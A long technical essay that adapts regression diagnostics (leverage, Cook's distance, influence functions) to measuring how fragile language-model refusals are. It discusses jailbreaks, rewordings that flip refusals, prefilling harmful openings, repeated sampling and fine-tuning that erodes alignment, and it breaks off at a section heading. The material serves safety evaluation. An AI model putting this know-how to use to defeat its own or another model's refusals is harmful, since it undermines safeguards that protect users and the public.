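# Statistical sensitivity diagnostics as measures of how brittle an aligned behaviour is

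## Regression diagnostics, aligned behaviour and jailbreaks

Sensitivity diagnostics measure how far the conclusions of a fitted statistical model depend on particular data points or assumptions. Statisticians developed the best-known ones for linear regression in the 1970s, to find results that rested on a single observation. A large language model is also a fitted model, with billions of adjustable numbers instead of a slope and an intercept, and one can ask the same kind of question about its behaviour. If it refuses to help with a crime, as its developers intended, how small a change would make it help?

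Ordinary safety tests don't measure how brittle an aligned behaviour is. Suppose that Model A and Model B both get a perfect score by refusing all 500 harmful requests in a test set. Model A still refuses after someone rewords the requests or retrains it lightly on unrelated material, while Model B complies after a slight change of either kind.

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) compared the choices of 12 language models in safety-related scenarios. On one of its tests, all 12 had an accuracy above 90%. Their brittleness rates, which depend on how those choices fare once the context changes, ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was a poor guide to brittleness. The rank correlation between the two was 0.29, and it fell to 0.08 when the Llama model was left out. Regression diagnostics measure this kind of sensitivity to a single observation. The scenarios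 asked models to pick an answer, so the figures do not apply directly to refusals of harmful requests.

Here, brittleness means how small a change is enough to make a behaviour fail. The kind of change has to be specified, because a behaviour could survive reworded prompts but fail after the model is retrained.

### Alignment training, refusal and jailbreaks

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and writes by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. Its weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text its developers want it to produce.

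A model gets most of its general ability from pretraining on a very large body of text. Developers then use alignment training to make it follow instructions and turn down harmful ones. They train it on examples of good answers, or on ratings of its answers by people or other models. An aligned behaviour is one that this training was meant to instil. The main example here is refusal, where the model declines a request. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Much alignment training is fine-tuning, and anyone with access to the weights can fine-tune the model again, which can make its behaviour better or worse.

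A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. It changes the model's input but not its weights. Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attack prompts that the model complies with, as decided by a stated judge, which may be a person or another model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls ASR a standard metric in the literature on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults.

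Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that can't be meaningfully compared. For example, a model that fails on 10% of requests after one attempt at each is very different from one that fails on 10% after 50 attempts at each. Even a well-measured rate counts failures only on the prompts that someone tried, and a rate of zero doesn't show how close the model came to failing.

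### A regression on five points

The statistical tools are easiest to follow on a regression small enough to check by hand. This example has five observations, with x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and y = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Least squares picks the straight line that minimises the sum of squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. Here that line is ŷ = 1.4 + 0.4x, and it accounts for 80% of the variation in y. An analyst with only this summary would report that y rises by 0.4 for each unit of x.

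But the first four points lie exactly on the line y = x, which has a slope of 1. The point at x = 10 alone brings the slope down to 0.4.

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Studentised residual | Cook's distance | Slope without this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.38 | −1.24 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.28 | −0.29 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
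| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.4 | −0.4 | 0.92 | −1.73 | 17.25 | 1.00 |

The residual is the gap between what the analyst observed and what the line predicts:

eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ

The residuals, which most people check first, are misleading here. The point at x = 4 has the largest residual, 1.0, but deleting it lowers the whole line by 0.25 and leaves the slope unchanged at 0.4. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) explains that a point at the mean of x has no effect on the slope, whatever its y value, and the mean here is 4. The point at x = 10 has a residual of only −0.4, but deleting it raises the slope from 0.4 to 1.0.

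Leverage captures what is special about x = 10. With one predictor it is

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where n is the number of points and x̄ is the mean of x. For the last point this gives 0.20 + 36/50 = 0.92. The figure has a concrete meaning: raise the observed y at x = 10 by 1 and the fitted value there rises by 0.92. At x = 4 the same change moves the fitted value by only 0.20. Leverages always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to p, the number of coefficients, which is 2 here (intercept and slope). So the last point takes up nearly half of the total.

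With several predictors, the leverages are the diagonal entries of the matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where each row of X holds the predictor values for one observation. A point can have high leverage because its combination of values is unusual, even if each value is ordinary by itself. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, gave this as a reason to compute leverages, since scatter plots of one or two variables at a time can miss such a point.

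Leverage measures only an observation's potential influence, because its formula does not include y. If the last observation had been y = 10, its leverage would still have been 0.92, but deleting it would not have changed the fitted coefficients.

High leverage also explains the small residual. A point far from the rest draws the line close to itself, so the line nearly passes through it. The usual correction is to divide each residual by an estimate of its own standard deviation, which gives the studentised residual:

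rᵢ = eᵢ / √(MSE · (1 − hᵢ))

MSE, the mean squared error, is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p, which is 2/3 in this example. The correction helps, since the last point's value, −1.73, is now the largest in magnitude in the column. The common practice of flagging values beyond 2 would still miss it, because with five points and two coefficients no studentised residual can exceed √3, about 1.73, in magnitude.

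### Gradient and Hessian

This small model's loss is the sum of squared residuals. Two ideas from calculus, both common in work on language models, describe how a loss behaves near given parameter values.

The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. At the least-squares line every entry is zero, since no small adjustment improves the fit. No formula gives the best weights for a language model, so training moves the weights a short step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats this a very large number of times.

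The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives: how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. It measures curvature. If θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient, H for the Hessian and δ for a small move, then

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

At a minimum the middle term vanishes, and the Hessian alone decides how quickly the loss rises in each direction.

In the five-point regression, tilting the line about its centre by an amount δ raises the loss by 50δ². Without the last point, the increase is only 5δ², so nine-tenths of the curvature in the slope comes from one observation. The high curvature means that the data determine the slope precisely, which is usually a good sign, but here the slope changes if that one point is removed. Leverage and the Hessian are closely related, since the Hessian of this loss is 2XᵀX and the leverage formula contains the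 inverse of XᵀX. Influence functions also use an inverse Hessian, to estimate the effect of deleting data from models far too large to refit.

### Cook's distance and DFFITS

The direct way to find out whether a point matters is to delete it, refit the model and see what moves. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, turned this into a single number. Cook's distance is the sum of squared changes in all the fitted values when point i is gone, on a scale set by the noise in the data:

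Dᵢ = Σⱼ(ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎)² / (p · MSE)

where ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎ is the fitted value for point j from the model without point i. For linear regression some algebra removes the need to refit anything:

Dᵢ = [eᵢ² / (p · MSE)] × [hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²]

One bracket holds the residual and the other holds the leverage. For the last point, the residual bracket is 0.16/1.33 = 0.12 and the leverage bracket is 0.92/0.0064 = 143.75, so their product is 17.25. For the point at x = 4, the brackets are 0.75 and 0.31, and their product is 0.23. The point at x = 4 has the smaller product, even though its residual is two and a half times as large, because its leverage bracket is about 460 times smaller.

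Cook complained that analysts had two numbers for each point, a studentised residual and a variance, but no agreed way to weigh them together. The paper describes four imaginary points that have exactly the same influence on the fit after accounting for leverage, although their studentised residuals run from 1 to 5.2. Most readers would pick the point with the largest residual as the dangerous one, but some of the points are influential because y is unusual and others because x is.

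The same paper uses real data to relate US employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year 1951 has the largest Cook's distance but neither the largest studentised residual nor the highest leverage, so looking for the highest value of either measure alone would have missed it. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

DFFITS, short for "difference in fits", looks only at the deleted point's own fitted value:

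DFFITSᵢ = (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ₍ᵢ₎) / √(MSE₍ᵢ₎ · hᵢ)

Here MSE₍ᵢ₎ is the mean squared error of the model fitted without point i. Deleting the point at x = 4 changes its fitted value by 0.25, and its DFFITS is 0.91. For the last point, the fitted value is 5.4 with the point and 10 without it, a change of −4.6. Its DFFITS is undefined because the other four points lie perfectly on a line, so MSE₍ᵢ₎ is zero and the formula divides by it. This happens because the example data are so tidy, but it shows that a scaled diagnostic can break down where the raw change is largest.

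Penn State's *Influential Points*, a set of course notes, gives a similar but less tidy example, with y values of 2.1, 3.8, 5.2 and 2.1 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 10. The point at x = 10 has a residual of −0.42, while another point has a residual of 1.77. A line fitted to the other three points predicts 16.1 at x = 10, where the observed value is 2.1.

Roy Welsch and Edwin Kuh introduced DFFITS in a 1977 working paper, and it became widely known through *Regression Diagnostics* (1980), the book they wrote with David Belsley. The working paper's general idea was to perturb a model's inputs and watch the outputs. Welsch and Kuh counted the data, the parameters and the assumptions about error as inputs, and a perturbation could be a deletion or a derivative. They wanted small changes in the inputs to produce small changes in the outputs. They also wanted to know how large a perturbation could be before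 everything broke down, which is very nearly the definition of brittleness given above. Cook developed the derivative approach in 1986 under the name local influence.

### Groups of points and cut-offs

Deleting one point at a time can miss influential points that lie close together. Penn State's notes include data on infection risk in 112 US hospitals, two of which have unusually long patient stays and pull the regression line towards themselves. If either one is deleted, the other still keeps the line close to both, so the residuals from single deletions flag neither. Deleting groups of points could catch such cases, but the number of possible groups grows so fast that checking them all soon becomes impossible. Carnegie Mellon University's advice at this point is that "you have to think". The problem is likely to be much worse for language models, whose training data may contain thousands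 of near-identical refusals.

In 1977, Cook proposed judging the size of a Cook's distance by using confidence regions, the sets of coefficient values that are reasonably compatible with the data. Deleting a point moves the estimate to the edge of one of these regions, and a higher-percentage region means a larger distance. A move to the edge of the 50% region may be cause for concern, and ideally deleting any single point would leave the estimate well inside the 10% region. In the five-point example, deleting the last point moves the estimate to the edge of roughly the 98% region.

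Textbooks have since settled on simpler rules. For Cook's distance, Penn State suggests a closer look at points above 0.5 and treats a point above 1 as quite likely to be influential. For leverage, Welsch and Kuh used a cutoff of twice the average, 2p/n, and others use 3p/n. With five points (n) and two coefficients (p), these cutoffs are 0.8 and 1.2. The point at x = 10 has leverage above 0.8, but no point can exceed 1.2 because leverage is at most 1.

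The rules also give conflicting results. In one of Penn State's datasets, a point with an unusual y value and an ordinary x value has a DFFITS of 1.55, well above the guideline of 0.82, but a Cook's distance of 0.36, below the guideline of 0.5. Deleting the point changes the slope from 5.04 to 5.12, which hardly matters for most purposes.

Camilleri, Alter and Cribbie (2024), in *Identifying Influential Observations in Multiple Regression*, measured how much the choice of rule matters. They simulated normally distributed data with no planted outliers, 5,000 times under each of 210 combinations of conditions. Cook's distance flagged fewer than 1% of the points with a cut-off of 0.5 or 1, and about 5% to 7% with a popular cut-off that shrinks as the sample grows. DFFITS with a size-adjusted cut-off flagged 7% to 17%, and between 20% and 90% when the procedure repeatedly removed the worst point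 and recomputed. All of these were ordinary points, so the differences come only from the rules.

For this reason statisticians treat the cut-offs as conventions for choosing which points to inspect, not as significance tests. A point above the cut-off may be a typing mistake, or it may be the most informative observation in the dataset. Welsch and Kuh compared the second case to the "crucial experiment" that every researcher hopes for, but still thought it worth knowing how much the estimates depended on it. For doubtful cases, Penn State advises running the analysis with and without the point and reporting both results.

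### From data points to training examples

The proposal is that an aligned behaviour can depend on a few training examples or a small part of the network, much as the slope of 0.4 depended on the point at x = 10. In the basic version of the analogy, a training example corresponds to a data point, and the model's refusal of a given prompt corresponds to a fitted value. A perfect score on a safety test then corresponds to small residuals. It shows that the model gives the right answers on the prompts tested, but not how many training examples, or how much of the network, those answers depend on.

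Welsch and Kuh's broader notion of perturbation allows other versions that change the model's weights, internal activity or prompt. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) changes the prompt. It treats refusal as a local boundary that a small rewording might cross, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with rewordings that kept the request's meaning. Refusals flipped more than 20% of the time for some kinds of request, such as those for ransomware notes, but never flipped in either model for requests for working malware. An average over both kinds would have hidden this difference, much as the 80% fit hid the last point.

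The analogy should be treated with caution. Unlike a regression, a large neural network has no single best fit and no exact formula for how deleting a data point changes it. A refusal either happens or does not, so measuring small changes, as one can with a fitted value, requires first choosing a score that can vary by small amounts. Near-copies in the training data may also make each example look unimportant on its own, as with the two hospitals.

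The most serious doubt is whether these diagnostics can predict vulnerability to jailbreaks. They test how deleting a training example changes the model, whereas a jailbreak leaves the model fixed and changes the prompt. A jailbreak's author also searches for wording that works, while the statistician deletes each point in turn, whatever its effect. A refusal might therefore survive every deletion and still fail on the first clever prompt. The mathematics of regression doesn't rule this out, so using such a diagnostic has to be justified by evidence that it predicts which models, and which refusals, real jailbreaks defeat.

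## Choosing what to score and what to perturb

Before computing any diagnostic for refusal, one has to choose a score, something to perturb and a rule for what counts as a failure. Each choice can change which of two models looks more brittle.

### Yes/no verdicts

The simplest score is based on the finished response. A program can search it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", or a second model can read it and judge whether it is harmful. The two methods can give very different results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same harmful requests were repeated word for word to a model. The success rate eventually reached 100% according to the phrase check, 50% according to the language model Qwen3, and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. Presumably many responses contained neither a refusal phrase nor usable help.

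Even a perfect judge returns "refused" until the response is no longer a refusal, so the verdict's slope is zero almost everywhere, and plotting the verdict against noise in the weights tends to produce a step.

A verdict also doesn't show how a failure happened. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 pairings of a model with a type of jailbreak. Llama with one type and Mistral with another had nearly equal success rates, 55.0% and 56.7%. The paper also tracked the balance between compliant and refusing words at each token (a word or piece of a word) as the models wrote. By that measure, the two pairings differed about as much as harmful and harmless requests normally do.

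A refuse-or-comply score would count a safe partial answer as a failure, even if the model was trained to give one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer where older models would have refused outright. The training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a harmless overview of a risky subject can receive a higher reward than a bare refusal. Models trained this way have to be scored on whether the content is harmful.

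### Refusal probability and refusal margin

Scores that can change by small amounts come from the model's probabilities, for example the log-probability of a fixed refusal phrase. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used "I can't" for a small Llama model and checked it against 11,000 labelled responses. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals. The log-probability had an AUROC of 0.764, which is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant response. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect score would give 1.

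A score based on one fixed phrase can collapse when further training changes the model's wording, for example from "I can't" to "Sorry", even if the model refuses as often as before. Adding up the probabilities of many phrases helps, but short phrases then dominate the sum because every extra token lowers a phrase's probability. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore also uses a version that divides the log-probability by the phrase's length.

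The refusal margin compares refusing with complying. If p is the probability of refusing, the margin is the log-odds

m = log(p / (1 − p))

A margin of 0 means even odds, 2 means an 88% chance of refusing, and 6 means 99.75%. Calculating p exactly would require considering every possible response, so researchers usually look only at the first token. *Steering to Say No* (2026), for example, adds up the probabilities of refusal-related first tokens such as "Sorry" and "I", and compares the total with the total for all other tokens.

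This shortcut works because refusals are formulaic. In a test reported in *SDialog* (2025), "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of replies to harmful requests, while for harmless requests the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also found that "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers.

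The first-token margin is least reliable near zero, which is where the most fragile refusals are. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) compared the sign of this margin with judges' labels for 180 responses from one model. The two agreed on 81% of all responses and on 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below −3. Agreement was 70% for responses produced after the researchers had disabled part of the refusal mechanism, where margins were close to zero. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines the margin on whole responses, which covers more than the opening but makes the result depend on which responses are compared.

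### How much the first few words decide

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why the opening of a response matters so much. On 330 harmful instructions, the aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then made the base model, which had been pretrained but not aligned, start its responses in similar ways. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned in pretraining that text with such an opening rarely goes on to help.

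Alignment training can produce an excellent safety score by changing little more than the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models along the text of harmful answers and found that they differed far more in the first few tokens than later on. Once a response contained the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate at which the aligned models continued harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%. A large first-token margin is good evidence that a model will refuse a given prompt, but it gives no information about what the model will do once a harmful answer has begun.

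According to the theory in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), this pattern reinforces itself because the first training step leaves the probabilities of later tokens close to the base model's, which keeps the training signal at those positions weak in the following steps. But a different training method can make alignment less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports one that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did at token positions 20 to 100. A first-token score would miss most of that improvement.

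Choosing a position is harder in reasoning models because they write out their thinking before they answer, so their first token begins the thinking. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that the text of this token was of little use for predicting a refusal in four open models. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity at the same token predicted the final outcome far better, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking.

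*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a less stable refusal signal in poorly aligned reasoning models, where it dropped sharply at the end of the thinking. The Phi and Qwen3 families showed little or no drop, and they supplied two of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested, so this result and theirs may both be right. For at least some models, a score taken early in the thinking would look much safer than one taken at the end.

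### Margin, slope and the distance to a flip

A large margin is not enough to make a refusal robust, because the margin may fall quickly under perturbation. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to whatever one perturbs. For a small perturbation δ,

m(δ) ≈ m + gᵀδ

The shortest δ that brings the margin to zero points directly against the gradient, and its length is

distance to a flip ≈ m / ‖g‖

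where ‖g‖, the gradient norm, is the length of g. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, used this formula to train image classifiers, and applied it to hidden layers as well as to the input. The norm has to match the way one measures size. If the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any single number, for example, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

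In a new pair of imaginary models, model A has a margin of 6 and a gradient norm of 3, so it flips at a distance of 2. Model B has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 0.2, so it flips at a distance of 10. Model A is more confident than model B but also more brittle.

Using the refusal probability p instead of the margin m can reverse this ranking, because p flattens out, or saturates, at large margins. Its slope with respect to m is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.105 at a margin of 2 to 0.0025 at a margin of 6. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that beyond about 99% confidence, a case ten times further from the boundary gets practically the same score.

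| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal margin | 6 | 2 |
| Gradient norm of the margin | 3 | 0.2 |
| Distance to a flip, from the margin | 2 | 10 |
| Refusal probability | 0.998 | 0.881 |
| Slope p(1 − p) | 0.0025 | 0.105 |
| Gradient norm of the probability | 0.0074 | 0.021 |
| Distance to a flip, from the probability | 67 | 18 |

The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the margin multiplied by p(1 − p). By this measure, Model B appears almost three times as sensitive as Model A, and linear extrapolation along the flat curve to p = 0.5 puts Model A's flip at a distance of 67. A probability-based sensitivity would rank models with equal margin gradient norms only by their confidence. The log-probability of refusing has the same fault, since its slope with respect to the margin is 1 − p, which is also about 0.0025 for Model A.

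Rounding can make matters worse. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen show in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) that standard software rounds one part of the gradient to exactly zero once the favoured token's margin over all others passes about 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit number format, or 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic. If Model A's refusal depended on one opening token, its margin of 6 would already exceed the bf16 threshold. Computing the margin directly from the model's raw token scores avoids the problem.

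The distance formula has its own weakness because it treats a curved function as straight. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, checked it on a small network that classified images as ships or planes. They used numerical optimisation to find the nearest image on the boundary between the two classes. The formula gave about half the true distance for images very close to the boundary, but for others it was too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. Errors this uneven could easily reverse the order of Models A and B, whose distances differ by a factor of five.

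Following the gradient's direction until the classification changed worked better. The distance found this way averaged 1.06 times the true distance, although for 7% of the images the search left the range of valid images before the classification changed. The network was tiny by current standards, but the same check is possible on a language model's weights or internal activity, and it seems worth the small extra effort.

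### What to perturb, and by how much

A perturbation can be applied in five places. Changing the training data tests which examples the refusal depends on. Changing the weights imitates later fine-tuning, or compression that stores the weights less precisely. Changing the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt, tests how secure the refusal is at a given layer. The input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, can be varied continuously, unlike words. Rewording the prompt comes closest to a jailbreak, but it is impossible to take a derivative with respect to wording, and there is no standard unit for the size of a rewording.

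One then has to choose between the average and the worst case. The distance to a flip is a worst-case measure because it assumes the most damaging direction. A perturbation of size r spread randomly over d coordinates typically changes the margin by only about r‖g‖/√d. With 10,000 coordinates, a random perturbation of size 2 moves Model A's margin by about 0.06, while the worst one of that size removes the entire margin of 6.

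Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, use an average-case measure for weights:

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

f is the loss on safety data, v is random noise, ρ sets the size of the noise, and E is the average over many draws. First-order effects cancel in this average because each direction is as likely as its opposite, so for small noise the average reflects the curvature of the loss. This makes it a suitable measure for accidental damage such as compression. Jailbreaks are closer to worst-case perturbations, though no prompt can produce every possible change in the activations.

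Average and worst-case results also differ when requests are reworded. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the reworded requests and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But 27.7% of the original prompts for GPT-4o and 31.8% for GPT-4.1 failed in at least one of their 25 rewordings. Even these figures understate the worst case, because the rewordings were not adapted to the models' answers.

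Comparing models also requires a common scale. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) notes that rescaling the layers of a common type of network changes the distances measured inside it without changing any of its decisions. The paper therefore divides the distances by a measure of how much the layer's activations vary. For example, if activations typically have length 10 in Model A and length 100 in Model B, the flip distances of 2 and 10 become 20% and 10%, and Model B is now the more brittle one.

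Noise in the weights raises the same issue, since a fixed ρ disturbs a layer of small weights proportionally more than a layer of large ones. Park and colleagues found that raw margins based on word lists were also not comparable between Llama and Qwen, so they rescaled each model's margins against its results on harmful and harmless prompts.

Access to the model often determines the choice. Someone outside the company that made it may only be able to send prompts and read the replies.

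| Choice | Interface alone? | Weights | Gradients | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict, or refusal rate over many samples | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refusal log-probability or margin | Only if it returns the probabilities of the chosen tokens | Otherwise needed | No | No |
| Rewording the prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random noise in embeddings, activations or weights | No | Needed | No | No |
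| Distance to a flip in embeddings, activations or weights | No | Needed | Needed | No |
| Deleting training examples and retraining | No | Needed | Needed for retraining | Needed |
| Estimating the effect of deletion without retraining | No | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Many interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Park and colleagues warn that this is not enough to compute their margin, since the relevant words may not be on the list. Gradients are less strictly required. Liu and colleagues estimate slopes without them by evaluating the loss at two nearby settings of the weights and taking the difference, though this needs more runs and gives a noisier estimate.

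### One try or many

Because of random sampling, the same prompt can bring a refusal once and compliance the next time. If each try has an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

An outcome with a 0.1% chance per try has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 tries. Model A, with a margin of 6, has a 0.25% chance of complying per try and a 92% chance of complying at least once in 1,000 tries. Model B has a 12% chance per try and a 72% chance of complying at least once in only ten. Model B is therefore weaker against someone who simply repeats a request, even though it tolerates a larger perturbation. If both models always chose their most likely response, repeating a request would not help against either.

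The result also depends on the counting rule. One rule counts a request as broken if at least one try succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting it only if every try succeeds, to measure reliable attacks. If each try independently has a 50% chance of success, a request tried ten times has a 99.9% chance of counting as broken under the first rule and a 0.1% chance under the second. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures consistency instead. It collects 20 responses to each prompt, sorts them into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and calls the prompt unstable if fewer than 16 fall into the same category.

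The average chance of failure per try is not enough to predict how many requests will fail at least once over many tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's chance as unknown and different from the others. If the average is 0.1% and every request has exactly that chance, about 63% of requests will fail at least once in 1,000 tries. If the average is the same but one request in 100 has a 10% chance and the rest have none, only 1% of requests will fail.

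The GPT-4o rewordings show this kind of clustering. If every prompt had the average failure rate of 4.4% per rewording, about 67% of prompts would have failed at least once in 25 rewordings, but only 27.7% did.

Very rare failures may not appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely such failures are from the queries that come closest to failing. For each query they measure the probability q of the unwanted output, even if that output never appears in the test. They then look at how high q is among the most dangerous 1% of queries, then the top 0.1%, and so on. In many cases −log q shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the group becomes ten times smaller, and they extend that pattern to query volumes they have not tested.

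For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries all have a q of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 0.1% all have a q of at least 0.1%. As powers of ten, these thresholds are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent is multiplied by 0.75 when the queries become ten times rarer. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives exponents of −2.25 and −1.69, so the most dangerous query in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance of producing the output.

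Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer. That probability takes little compute to calculate but, like the log-probability of "I can't", it doesn't count the same content phrased differently. In a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest q would exceed 50%.

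The method fits its line to only ten queries, so an unusual sample can distort the fit. It also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, but a person attempting a jailbreak can change approach after each refusal.

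## Measuring sensitivity to the training data

Applying case deletion to a neural network takes a lot of computation. There is no exact formula for the effect of a deletion, so the direct method is to retrain the network once for each example tested. If a fine-tuning run takes an hour and the dataset has 50,000 examples, testing all of them takes almost six years.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the computation needed for retraining as the reason for using influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting training data using only the trained model. The method comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to neural networks.

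### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n examples. An example is either in the dataset or not, and one cannot take a derivative of that. Koh and Liang therefore give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that θ̂(ε) minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε = 0 gives the original dataset, and ε = −1/n deletes z from it.

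At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where H is the Hessian of R. This is the rate at which the weights move as z gains weight. To get the effect on a behaviour, multiply by the gradient of its score. For the refusal margin m, and with ε = −1/n for a deletion,

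change in m ≈ (1/n) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient on the right is the pull of z on the weights, which tends to be strong if the model fits z badly. The gradient on the left shows which changes in the weights affect refusal. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. A single example can move the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but not where it curves steeply. So an example matters to refusal if it pulls the weights in a direction that affects refusal and in which the loss is nearly flat.

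The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and that training reached it. Koh and Liang tested what happens when these assumptions fail. They trained a network of 2,616 weights on images of handwritten digits and stopped before it converged. They then took the 100 training images with the highest estimated influence on one test image, deleted each in turn, and continued training. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

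They also showed that a model's predictions can depend heavily on a few examples. In a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, they kept only four children, three of whom had returned to hospital, and the resulting model made many mistakes about children. For one of these mistakes, the four children's influence scores were 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. The model's coefficients did not make this dependence clear, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a patient as a child.

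In another experiment, Koh and Liang targeted one test image at a time and changed a single training image too slightly for a person to notice. This flipped the classifier's answer on 57% of the test images it had previously got right. The classifier had only 1,800 training images, and they expected larger datasets to be harder to attack in this way.

### Testing the estimate on five points

In the five-point regression, the influence function gives a first-order estimate of how much deleting point i changes the slope: −(xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ / 50, where 50 is the sum of squared distances from the mean of x. The exact change is this estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the point's leverage.

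| Deleted point | Estimated change in slope | Actual change in slope | Actual ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | −0.048 | −0.077 | 1.6 |
| x = 2 | −0.008 | −0.011 | 1.4 |
| x = 3 | +0.008 | +0.010 | 1.3 |
| x = 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| x = 10 | +0.048 | +0.600 | 12.5 |

For the last point, the estimate is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5. It also gets the ranking wrong, giving the points at x = 1 and x = 10 equal influence when the second has almost eight times the effect of the first.

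The error arises because the formula uses the Hessian of the full dataset, which includes the nine-tenths of the slope's curvature that the last point contributes. The approximation is therefore least accurate for the most influential points. Recomputing the Hessian without the point gives exactly 0.6, but doing this for every example in a network's training data would require most of the computation that the approximation avoids. Most examples in a large dataset have too little leverage for this to be a problem, but a diagnostic for brittleness is meant to find the few with high leverage.

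### Groups of examples and the smallest reversing subset

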